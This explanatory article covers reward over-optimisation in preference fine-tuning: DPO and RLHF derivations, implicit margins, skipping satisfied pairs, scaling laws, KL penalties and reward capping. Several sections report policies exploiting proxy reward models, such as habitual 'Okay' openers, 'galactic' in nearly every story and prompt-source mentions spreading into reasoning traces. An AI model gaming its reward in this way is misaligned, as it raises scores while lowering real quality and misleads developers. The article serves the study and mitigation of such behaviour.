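# Reward over-optimisation in preference fine-tuning, and how far skipping already satisfied pairs limits it

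## Preference data, reward models and direct optimisation

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models. Developers gather prompts with two candidate answers each, record which answer a person (or another model acting as judge) prefers, and train the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. They use comparisons because it is often easier for people to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

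The comparisons are an imperfect proxy for what people want. Many training methods keep pushing the two answers in a pair apart after the model already ranks them correctly. Past some point, the model's fit to the comparisons can keep improving while its answers stall or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. One family of safeguards stops training on a pair once the model favours the preferred answer by a set margin. Methods define this margin differently, so a threshold that suits one definition can be meaningless for another.

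### From comparisons to a reward model

One item of preference data is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). To turn pairs into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

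$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The formula also places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent annotators who collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

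A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which developers often take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser.

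In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then grades fresh responses from the model being fine-tuned. That model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A frozen copy from before preference training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

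The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses that the policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference model for a modest gain in score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

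Drift is the policy's movement away from the reference model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, and another is the change in the likelihood of known responses, such as the winners and losers in the training data. The two measures can disagree because the KL divergence averages over responses the policy now generates, while the change in likelihood covers only responses in the dataset.

### Direct preference optimisation

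Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss on preference pairs from the RLHF objective in four steps.

1. Solve the objective exactly. For any reward $r$, the best policy is
$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$
To see why, rearrange the objective for one prompt into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice.

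2. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms gives
$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

3. Substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, once for the winner and once for the loser.

4. Subtract. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. The preference probability now depends only on the policy and the reference model.

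Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y)$ for the log ratio of a response $y$, which is $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The quantity inside the logistic function is then

$$z = \beta\,\big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log of its probability ratio, and $z$, the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, is the implicit margin relative to the reference model. The first step also implies that a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

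The logistic function is one choice among many. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat ranking a pair as binary classification and write the loss as $g(z)$, averaged over the data, where $g$ is a convex function. They show that the policy that globally minimises this loss is also the best KL-regularised policy for a reward model fitted with the same $g$. However, they warn that training may not keep the KL divergence low before it reaches that minimum. The table gives three common choices of $g$, with the loss of each at $z = 0.8$.

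| Loss | $g(z)$ | Method | Value at $z = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $-\log \sigma(z)$ | DPO | 0.371 |
| Squared | $(z - 1)^2$ | IPO (identity preference optimisation) | 0.040 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\, 1 - z)$ | SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | 0.200 |

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, examined 33 preference methods and found that ten, including DPO, reduce to the same canonical form. IPO and SLiC are not among them. The equivalence covers only how a method ranks responses and what its best decision would be, so the ten methods may still differ in how far the policy drifts during training.

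### One pair, worked through

In an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −60, summed over all its tokens, and the loser −50. Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are 0. This makes $z = 0$ and the DPO loss $\log 2$, about 0.693.

Suppose that after some training the policy gives the winner −56 and the loser −54. The calculation runs:

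- winner's log ratio: $-56 - (-60) = 4$, implicit reward $0.4$
- loser's log ratio: $-54 - (-50) = -4$, implicit reward $-0.4$
- implicit margin: $z = 0.4 - (-0.4) = 0.8$
- loss: $-\log \sigma(0.8) = -\log 0.690 \approx 0.371$

The gradient of the DPO loss pushes the winner's likelihood up and the loser's down, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-z)$. For this pair, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.31. At $z = 3$ it would be about 0.05. The weight never reaches zero, so DPO keeps training the policy on pairs it already ranks correctly.

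The margin does not show whether the winner has become more or less likely. In a different run, the policy might end at −64 for the winner and −62 for the loser. The log ratios are then −4 and −12, their difference is again 8, and $z$ is again 0.8. The loss is the same in both runs, although the winner in this one has become about 55 times less likely than it was under the reference model. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) traces several problems of preference training to the fact that a margin-based loss specifies good behaviour only through the difference between the two responses. When the winner's probability falls while its margin over the loser grows, the effect is called likelihood displacement.

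### Kinds of margin

An explicit margin is the difference between the scores a reward model or judge gives the two responses. If a reward model scores the winner at 3.1 and the loser at 1.9, the explicit margin is 1.2, however long the policy trains. The implicit margin depends on the policy, so it changes with every update.

A pair with a large explicit margin can therefore have no implicit margin. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, $z = 0$ for every pair at the first update, however far apart the judge's scores are. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same starting point, with a gradient weight of one half for each pair. Clear-cut and marginal comparisons thus begin DPO training with equal weight.

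Implicit margins themselves come with or without a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\beta\,(a_w - a_l), \qquad a_w = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $a_l$ is the same average for the loser and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. They divide by length because a longer response accumulates a lower total log-probability, and a loss on the raw totals would have to inflate long winners to compensate. Their loss also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from this difference before applying the logistic function.

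The two versions can give margins of opposite sign for the same pair. Suppose the invented winner has 28 tokens and the loser 36. After training, the policy gives them log-probabilities of −56 and −54, or −2.0 and −1.5 per token. The reference-free margin, before scaling by $\beta$, is −0.5, so the loser is still more likely per token, although the margin relative to the reference model is 0.8. DPO has improved the winner's position relative to the loser without reversing their order. This is common in practice. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, only about half of the training pairs also had the winner ahead in average log-likelihood.

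When a rule stops training on a pair at a target margin, the choice of margin affects whether the pair is trained on at all. A margin relative to the reference model starts at zero for every pair, so none can meet a positive target before training begins. With a reference-free margin, a pair may already meet the target because the starting model favours the winner, and it might never receive an update. The original SLiC uses a hinge on total log-probabilities, with no reference model and no division by length, whereas the row in the table above describes the form that later papers compare.

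### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "overoptimization" for the point at which optimising too hard against a learned reward model starts to hinder the true objective. Training optimises a proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward, a better measure of quality. In their experiments, a large fixed reward model supplied the gold reward in place of human annotators. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

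Definitions of reward over-optimisation vary in strictness. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, but they also describe performance that levels off as part of the same problem. The wider sense, in which true quality stalls or falls, is more useful for fine-tuning because once quality plateaus, further drift does not improve it. "Reward hacking" is a near-synonym, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group the two with several related terms in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

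A policy can drift further before over-optimising when its proxy reward is trained on more preference data. In a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues show that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Their experimental results, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies, fit this law well, though they optimised by selecting or reweighting responses rather than training a policy by gradient descent.

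Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model predicts its training examples better and new examples from the same source worse. For RLHF, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes overfitting of the reward model, whose loss on test comparisons can rise after a single pass through the data, from over-optimisation of the policy, whose true reward falls as it trains further against the finished reward model. A reward model with no sign of overfitting can still score responses inaccurately once the policy has learned to write ones unlike any in the comparisons.

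Over-optimisation is harder to define for DPO, because the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They compared the policy's accuracy at classifying preference pairs with its win rate, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 judged better than a reference summary. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that came entirely from larger models being better at both tasks. They also saw runs with loose KL constraints peak a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. No pair had been repeated by then, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline that followed. GPT-4's verdicts, the gold measure here, are better than the training signal but still some way short of human judgement.

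### Skipping satisfied pairs

Aligned-sample skipping sets the gradient to zero for any pair whose implicit margin is at or above a target $m$, and trains on the other pairs as usual. A hinge loss does this by design, and a developer can add an explicit cut-off to another loss for the same effect.

Papers use different terms for skipping already satisfied pairs. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, call it "data filtering", refer to "well-separated pairs" with zero gradients, and describe the target margin as a "cutoff point". *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) uses a "thresholded ranking loss" for image generators, which clips the margin once a sample meets the criterion. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) says that its hinge "sparsifies updates".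 It applies the hinge to each response's implicit reward separately, so one response in a pair can stop contributing to training before the other.

The motives also differ. The work on small models is mainly meant to reduce wasted computation and speed up convergence, whereas Wu and colleagues want to limit overfitting and over-optimisation. Faster training would meet the first aim but would be little evidence that a method limits overfitting or over-optimisation.

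"Filtering" is the name most likely to mislead, because other papers use it for permanently discarding pairs before training, usually based on an explicit margin. A skipped pair stays in the dataset. Because all pairs share the same network weights, updates on other pairs can pull its margin back below the target, and the model then trains on it again.

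## How optimisation exploits an explicit reward model, and what a cap on the reward does

Skipping satisfied pairs makes sense only if further training on them does harm. The clearest measurements of this harm come from reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, where researchers can compare the reward model's score with a better measure of quality during training. Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise, but the proxy they optimise is harder to observe. Researchers working with reward models have also developed a simpler method related to skipping, which caps the reward so that scores above the cap bring no further benefit.

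### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because a full curve needs enough fresh labels at many points in training to detect small differences. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They drew pairs of responses from a policy and marked the one with the higher gold score as the winner, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

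The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that had learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. The researchers optimised them against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they drew n responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the weights in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. They set the KL penalty to zero except in runs that tested the penalty itself.

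For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy follows directly from n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence from the original model of about 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

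### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Let $R$ be the gold reward, shifted so that the starting policy averages zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their measurements:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast that gain shrinks. Each method has its own fitted values for both. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$ in the RLHF objective.

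With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reinforcement-learning formula has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 1.5$. The gold reward therefore peaks at $R \approx 1.79$, where $d \approx 4.5$ and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. It falls back to zero, its value before training, when $\log d = \alpha/\beta = 2.5$, at $d \approx 12.2$ or about 148 nats. Since $d$ grows roughly in proportion to training steps, a run about 2.7 times as long as one that stops at the peak would lose everything it had gained.

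| With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | $d = 1.25$, KL 1.6 nats (n ≈ 12) | $d \approx 4.5$, KL 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Gold reward back at zero | $d = 2.5$, KL 6.3 nats (n ≈ 1,400) | $d \approx 12.2$, KL 148 nats |

The table uses the same coefficients for both columns to show the shapes of the curves. It can't be used to rank the methods, because their real coefficients differ.

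The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve from 20 nats to about 106 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. A larger proxy reward model has a similar effect. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed with size.

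More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline, though the coefficients varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher one. Policy size mattered less, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

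Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they checked it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the curves show how far a policy can safely move but not the proxy score at which training should stop.

People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. An experiment that defines a synthetic gold reward model as correct cannot measure the resulting harm.

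The same rise and fall occurs in current models with more realistic tasks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing, for 200 steps against reward models fitted to preference data. The reward-model score kept rising in both tasks, but benchmark performance peaked and then declined. By the end of training, it had fallen from 3.69 to 3.37 on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, and from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative-writing benchmark. Language models judged MindEval, so it is an imperfect gold measure, but the decline also appeared with a different judge model.

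### Why the score and the quality part

Random error in the reward model explains only part of the gap. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. A response with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold reward of 1, because on average half of its score is noise. The proxy therefore overestimates the gold reward of high-scoring responses, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward. As Gao and colleagues point out, noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall.

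They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where the rule no longer holds.

A related cause is a spurious feature, which correlates with quality in the preference data but does not produce it. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, the reward model learns to favour length. A policy can then raise its score by making answers longer without making them more informative.

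*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The starting policy can give three answers to a prompt. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable, and the reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
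|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the starting policy's output, this reward model looks reliable. Its score has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, and it correctly ranks A above B. It makes mistakes only on pairs that include C, which are about 8% of the pairs of different answers that the starting policy would generate.

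The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is once more the KL coefficient. Gans shows that as the coefficient shrinks towards zero, the policy settles entirely on C and true quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. Applying the formula at intermediate values gives the whole path:

| KL coefficient | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true quality | Probability of C |
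|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| 0.002 | 3.90 | 0.640 | 0.401 | 99.9% |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A, which improves both the score and the quality. Once B is almost gone, the only way to raise the average score is to move probability from A to C, which gains 0.02 in score but loses 0.5 in quality. The reward model was flawed from the start, but the flaw had little effect while C was rare and better moves were available. If the score had equalled true quality, training could not have lowered average quality below its starting level at any KL coefficient, as Gans also proves.

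In the runs of Baldo and colleagues, the equivalents of answer C were mostly habits of style and structure. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named the forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

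Opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when it happens across thousands of replies, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect the repetition. Baldo and colleagues gave the reward model more context by training the policy over several turns of a simulated conversation, so that the reward model scored each reply together with the policy's earlier ones. The benchmark result still rose and then fell.

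### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the penalty per nat is the same whether the policy moves towards better answers or towards exploiting the reward model. An exploit can also require only a small KL divergence. Moving all probability onto a set of responses that had probability $p$ at the start gives a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/p)$ nats if the policy keeps their relative frequencies. For a set with a starting probability of one in a million, this is 13.8 nats, less than the 20 nats at which the worked curve above peaks. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is about 1.4 points of reward, so an exploit that raises the score by more than this still gives a higher penalised reward than staying at the reference model.

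Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by repeating a reinforcement-learning run with different coefficients. The runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A larger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

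*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result for image generators. Models trained with reinforcement learning converged on recurring styles and colours that earned high rewards. When the reward was an automatic check that the right objects appeared, backgrounds became simpler or vanished. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar exploitation once they had reached comparable rewards. This similarity is a judgement from looking at the images, and the paper gives no figures for it.

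A larger KL penalty can improve the result of a run of fixed length without making the reward model any harder to exploit. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, using PPO. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate, the share of responses that another language model preferred to those of the starting policy. This is consistent with the earlier findings because Fu and colleagues compared runs after the same amount of training, when the run with the larger penalty had optimised less. Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence, and Liang and colleagues at the same reward.

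KL divergence is also an unreliable gauge of damage. Gao and colleagues found that both improvement and over-optimisation took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy score instead. Some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

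### Updating the reward model

The obvious remedy for a reward model that misjudges the policy's new responses is to collect comparisons of them, retrain the model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

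With the earlier coefficients and $d \approx 4.5$, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to about 4.28. This prediction is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model restores the first round's conditions, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the distances of successive rounds add up. It also cannot hold for unlimited $k$, because each round would then cover almost no distance, and the formula fails at such short distances. The extra term offsets only the erosion that $\beta$ describes and does not reduce the share of the score that is noise.

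Retraining on known exploits did much less in practice. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs in which the loser showed at least one habit that the policy had exploited and the winner showed none. They added these to roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. A policy trained against the new model again improved on the counselling benchmark and then declined, mostly through different habits. They retrained only once, and the labels for the new pairs came from the old reward model and a language-model judge instead of clinicians. Still, the result shows that nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to which exploits remain, as in the example with answer C.

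In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every step. Full retraining would take too much compute, so they train only its scoring layer and a small attention module. The module takes in the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that change as the policy learns. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new preference pair, which requires no human label.

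The reward model's accuracy on a test set of preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in runs with a 3-billion-parameter policy and to 78.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 38.2%, compared with 30.2% for the same reinforcement-learning method with a fixed reward model. These policies reached higher win rates while moving further from the reference model, which is more evidence that drift alone does not measure harm. The results do not show how long the benefit would last if training continued well past the usual stopping point.

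Frequent updating does not guarantee improvement either. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also updated the scoring layer without using the policy's hidden states. This brought small gains in dialogue but reduced the win rate on a summarisation task from 75.3% to 66.9%. The reward model supplied its own labels, so its mistakes could feed back into its training.

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and subtract penalties for exploits as they appear. In Baldo and colleagues' method, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores every five training steps, and can add to a list one undesirable habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every response for the listed habits and subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each one it finds. In counselling, the benchmark result peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, both higher than the best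 result without penalties. The method reacts only to habits that have already appeared in several responses, and the two extra models add computation to training.

### Capping the reward

A cap on the reward can be used without knowing what the exploit is. It replaces the score $r$ with $\min(r, c)$, so all responses that score above $c$ receive the same reward. Maximising the capped reward is the same as minimising $\max(0,\, c - r)$, which is a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) applied to the shortfall $c - r$.

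The effect of a cap depends on how training uses the reward. ReFL, published in 2023 with the ImageReward reward model, backpropagates the gradient of the score through an image generator's denoising steps. In such training, a ReLU on the shortfall gives an image no gradient once its score reaches the cap $c$. A hinge loss on preference pairs has the same shape, with the pair's margin in place of the score.

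Reinforcement learning usually compares a response with others to the same prompt, so a capped response can still become more likely. Suppose four responses score 6, 6, 5.5 and 3, and the cap is 5. Their rewards become 5, 5, 5 and 3, with an average of 4.5. The first three are still above average, so training still reinforces them. The cap removes only the incentive to prefer a 6 to a 5.5. Once all the sampled responses to a prompt reach the cap, the reward no longer causes updates for that prompt, though a KL penalty still can.

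In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained RLHF, which limits over-optimisation by adding constraints to training. For example, a constraint can hold the average score at or below a chosen level, using a multiplier that increases the pressure against further gains when the average is too high. Some responses can still score far above that level if others score below it, which a ceiling on each response would prevent.

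Fu and colleagues tested a ceiling directly by training with $\min(r, 5.0)$ as the reward. They found that a lower ceiling reduced exploitation, and that the win rate tended to fall once the reward had passed a certain level. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the hard ceiling with a smooth one:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. With several reference responses, PAR averages the results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to the reference response.

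The PAR reward can never exceed 1, and further gains in score soon add little to it. A lead of 3 points over the reference gives a reward of 0.95, and 2 more points add only about 0.04. The slope falls from 0.25 at a lead of 0 to 0.045 at a lead of 3 and 0.007 at a lead of 5. It never reaches zero, so PAR weakens the incentive to exploit high scores without removing it.

PAR had the highest win rate at the end of training among the methods that Fu and colleagues compared, and it beat the others by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also held up over two passes through the training data. Avoiding high scores may explain only part of this success. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make that prediction unstable. A bounded reward steadies the critic whether or not high scores are misleading, so the experiment does not separate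 this benefit from that of avoiding high scores. The researchers regard exploitation as unavoidable if training goes on long enough, and present PAR as a way to give developers a longer period in which to stop.

### Where the cap has to lie

Capping the reward does not by itself prevent exploitation. Fu and colleagues also tried the function $\sigma(3(x - 3))$, where $x$ is the response's lead in score over the reference response. It has the same upper limit of 1 as PAR, but it is almost flat at $x = 0$ and steepest at $x = 3$. Training with it started slowly and ended in exploitation. The function gave little reward for early improvements and much more for moving into the high-score range.

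In another comparison, they clipped each reward to within one standard deviation of a running average. This also failed, probably because the average rises with the policy's scores and raises the ceiling.

The table shows what happens in the three-answer example when a hard cap is applied to the scores at different heights. The KL coefficient stays at 0.005, a level at which uncapped training has already done serious damage.

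| Cap | Scores of A, B and C after capping | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.62, 0.48, 0.64 | 0.555 |
| 0.63 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.63 | 0.784 |
| 0.55 | 0.55, 0.48, 0.55 | 0.880 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.876 |
| 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.743 |

Above 0.62, the score of the best answer, A, a higher score no longer means higher quality. A cap at or below that level removes any reward for moving from A to C. With a cap of 0.55 or 0.50, quality ends higher than at any point without a cap. A cap of 0.63 only halves C's lead over A, so if the KL coefficient keeps shrinking, the policy still settles on C, though later, and quality falls to 0.4. A cap of 0.45 also erases the difference in reward between A and B, so the policy learns nothing.

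To find the right level for the cap, a developer needs a measure of quality that is independent of the proxy score, such as the win rates that Fu and colleagues plotted during training. The right level varies between reward models, because larger ones trained on more data stay accurate further from the starting policy.

A fixed reward ceiling of 5.0 might also be easy to reach on one prompt and out of reach on another. Preference pairs determine only the gaps between rewards for the same prompt, so raw scores for different prompts need not be comparable. PAR avoids this problem because it uses only the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

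Even a well-placed cap does not push the policy away from bad responses whose scores reach the cap. With the cap at 0.55, A and C earn the same reward and keep the relative frequencies they had at the start. This is harmless when C is rare. But if the starting policy had given A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%, average quality would have begun at 0.57. Strong optimisation under the same cap would remove B and leave one A for every three Cs, lowering average quality to about 0.53. Raising the score would reduce quality from the first step. Any cap above B's score of 0.48 would allow this drop, and a cap at or below 0.48 would stop all learning.

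## Why methods without a reward model drift too

Policies trained with DPO drift and over-optimise even though the DPO loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. This is partly because, on most preference data, no finite margin between the preferred and rejected responses minimises the logistic loss. The loss also doesn't determine the probabilities of responses outside the data, and an update that makes the rejected response less likely can make the preferred one less likely too.

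### A margin with no upper limit

The Bradley-Terry model can represent a unanimous preference only with an infinite reward gap, because $\sigma(t)$ approaches 1 without reaching it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy under DPO then never produces the loser, however large $\beta$ is. This is because the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is infinite when the gap is.

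This can happen even when true preferences are not unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). With only one annotator per pair, every preference in the dataset looks unanimous.

The simplest case has two possible responses to a prompt, each with a probability of 50% under the reference model, and one of them always wins. If the policy gives the winner probability $p$, the implicit margin relative to the reference model is $z = \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the DPO loss is

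$$-\log \sigma(z) = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

For every positive $\beta$, this loss keeps falling as $p$ rises and reaches zero only at $p = 1$. Changing $\beta$ affects only how soon the gradient fades. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy. Its squared loss has a minimum at $z = 1$, where $p = \sigma(1/\beta)$.

| $\beta$ | Winner's probability when DPO's gradient weight has fallen to 0.05 | Winner's probability at DPO's minimum | Winner's probability at IPO's minimum |
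|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 73% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 100% | 99.995% |

A large $\beta$ still limits how far DPO moves the policy in a run of limited length, because the gradient becomes small while the policy is still close to the reference model. In this example, the margin eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of gradient steps, so each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, and no run reaches the infinite margin. How far the policy moves from the reference model depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training, so stopping early can help.

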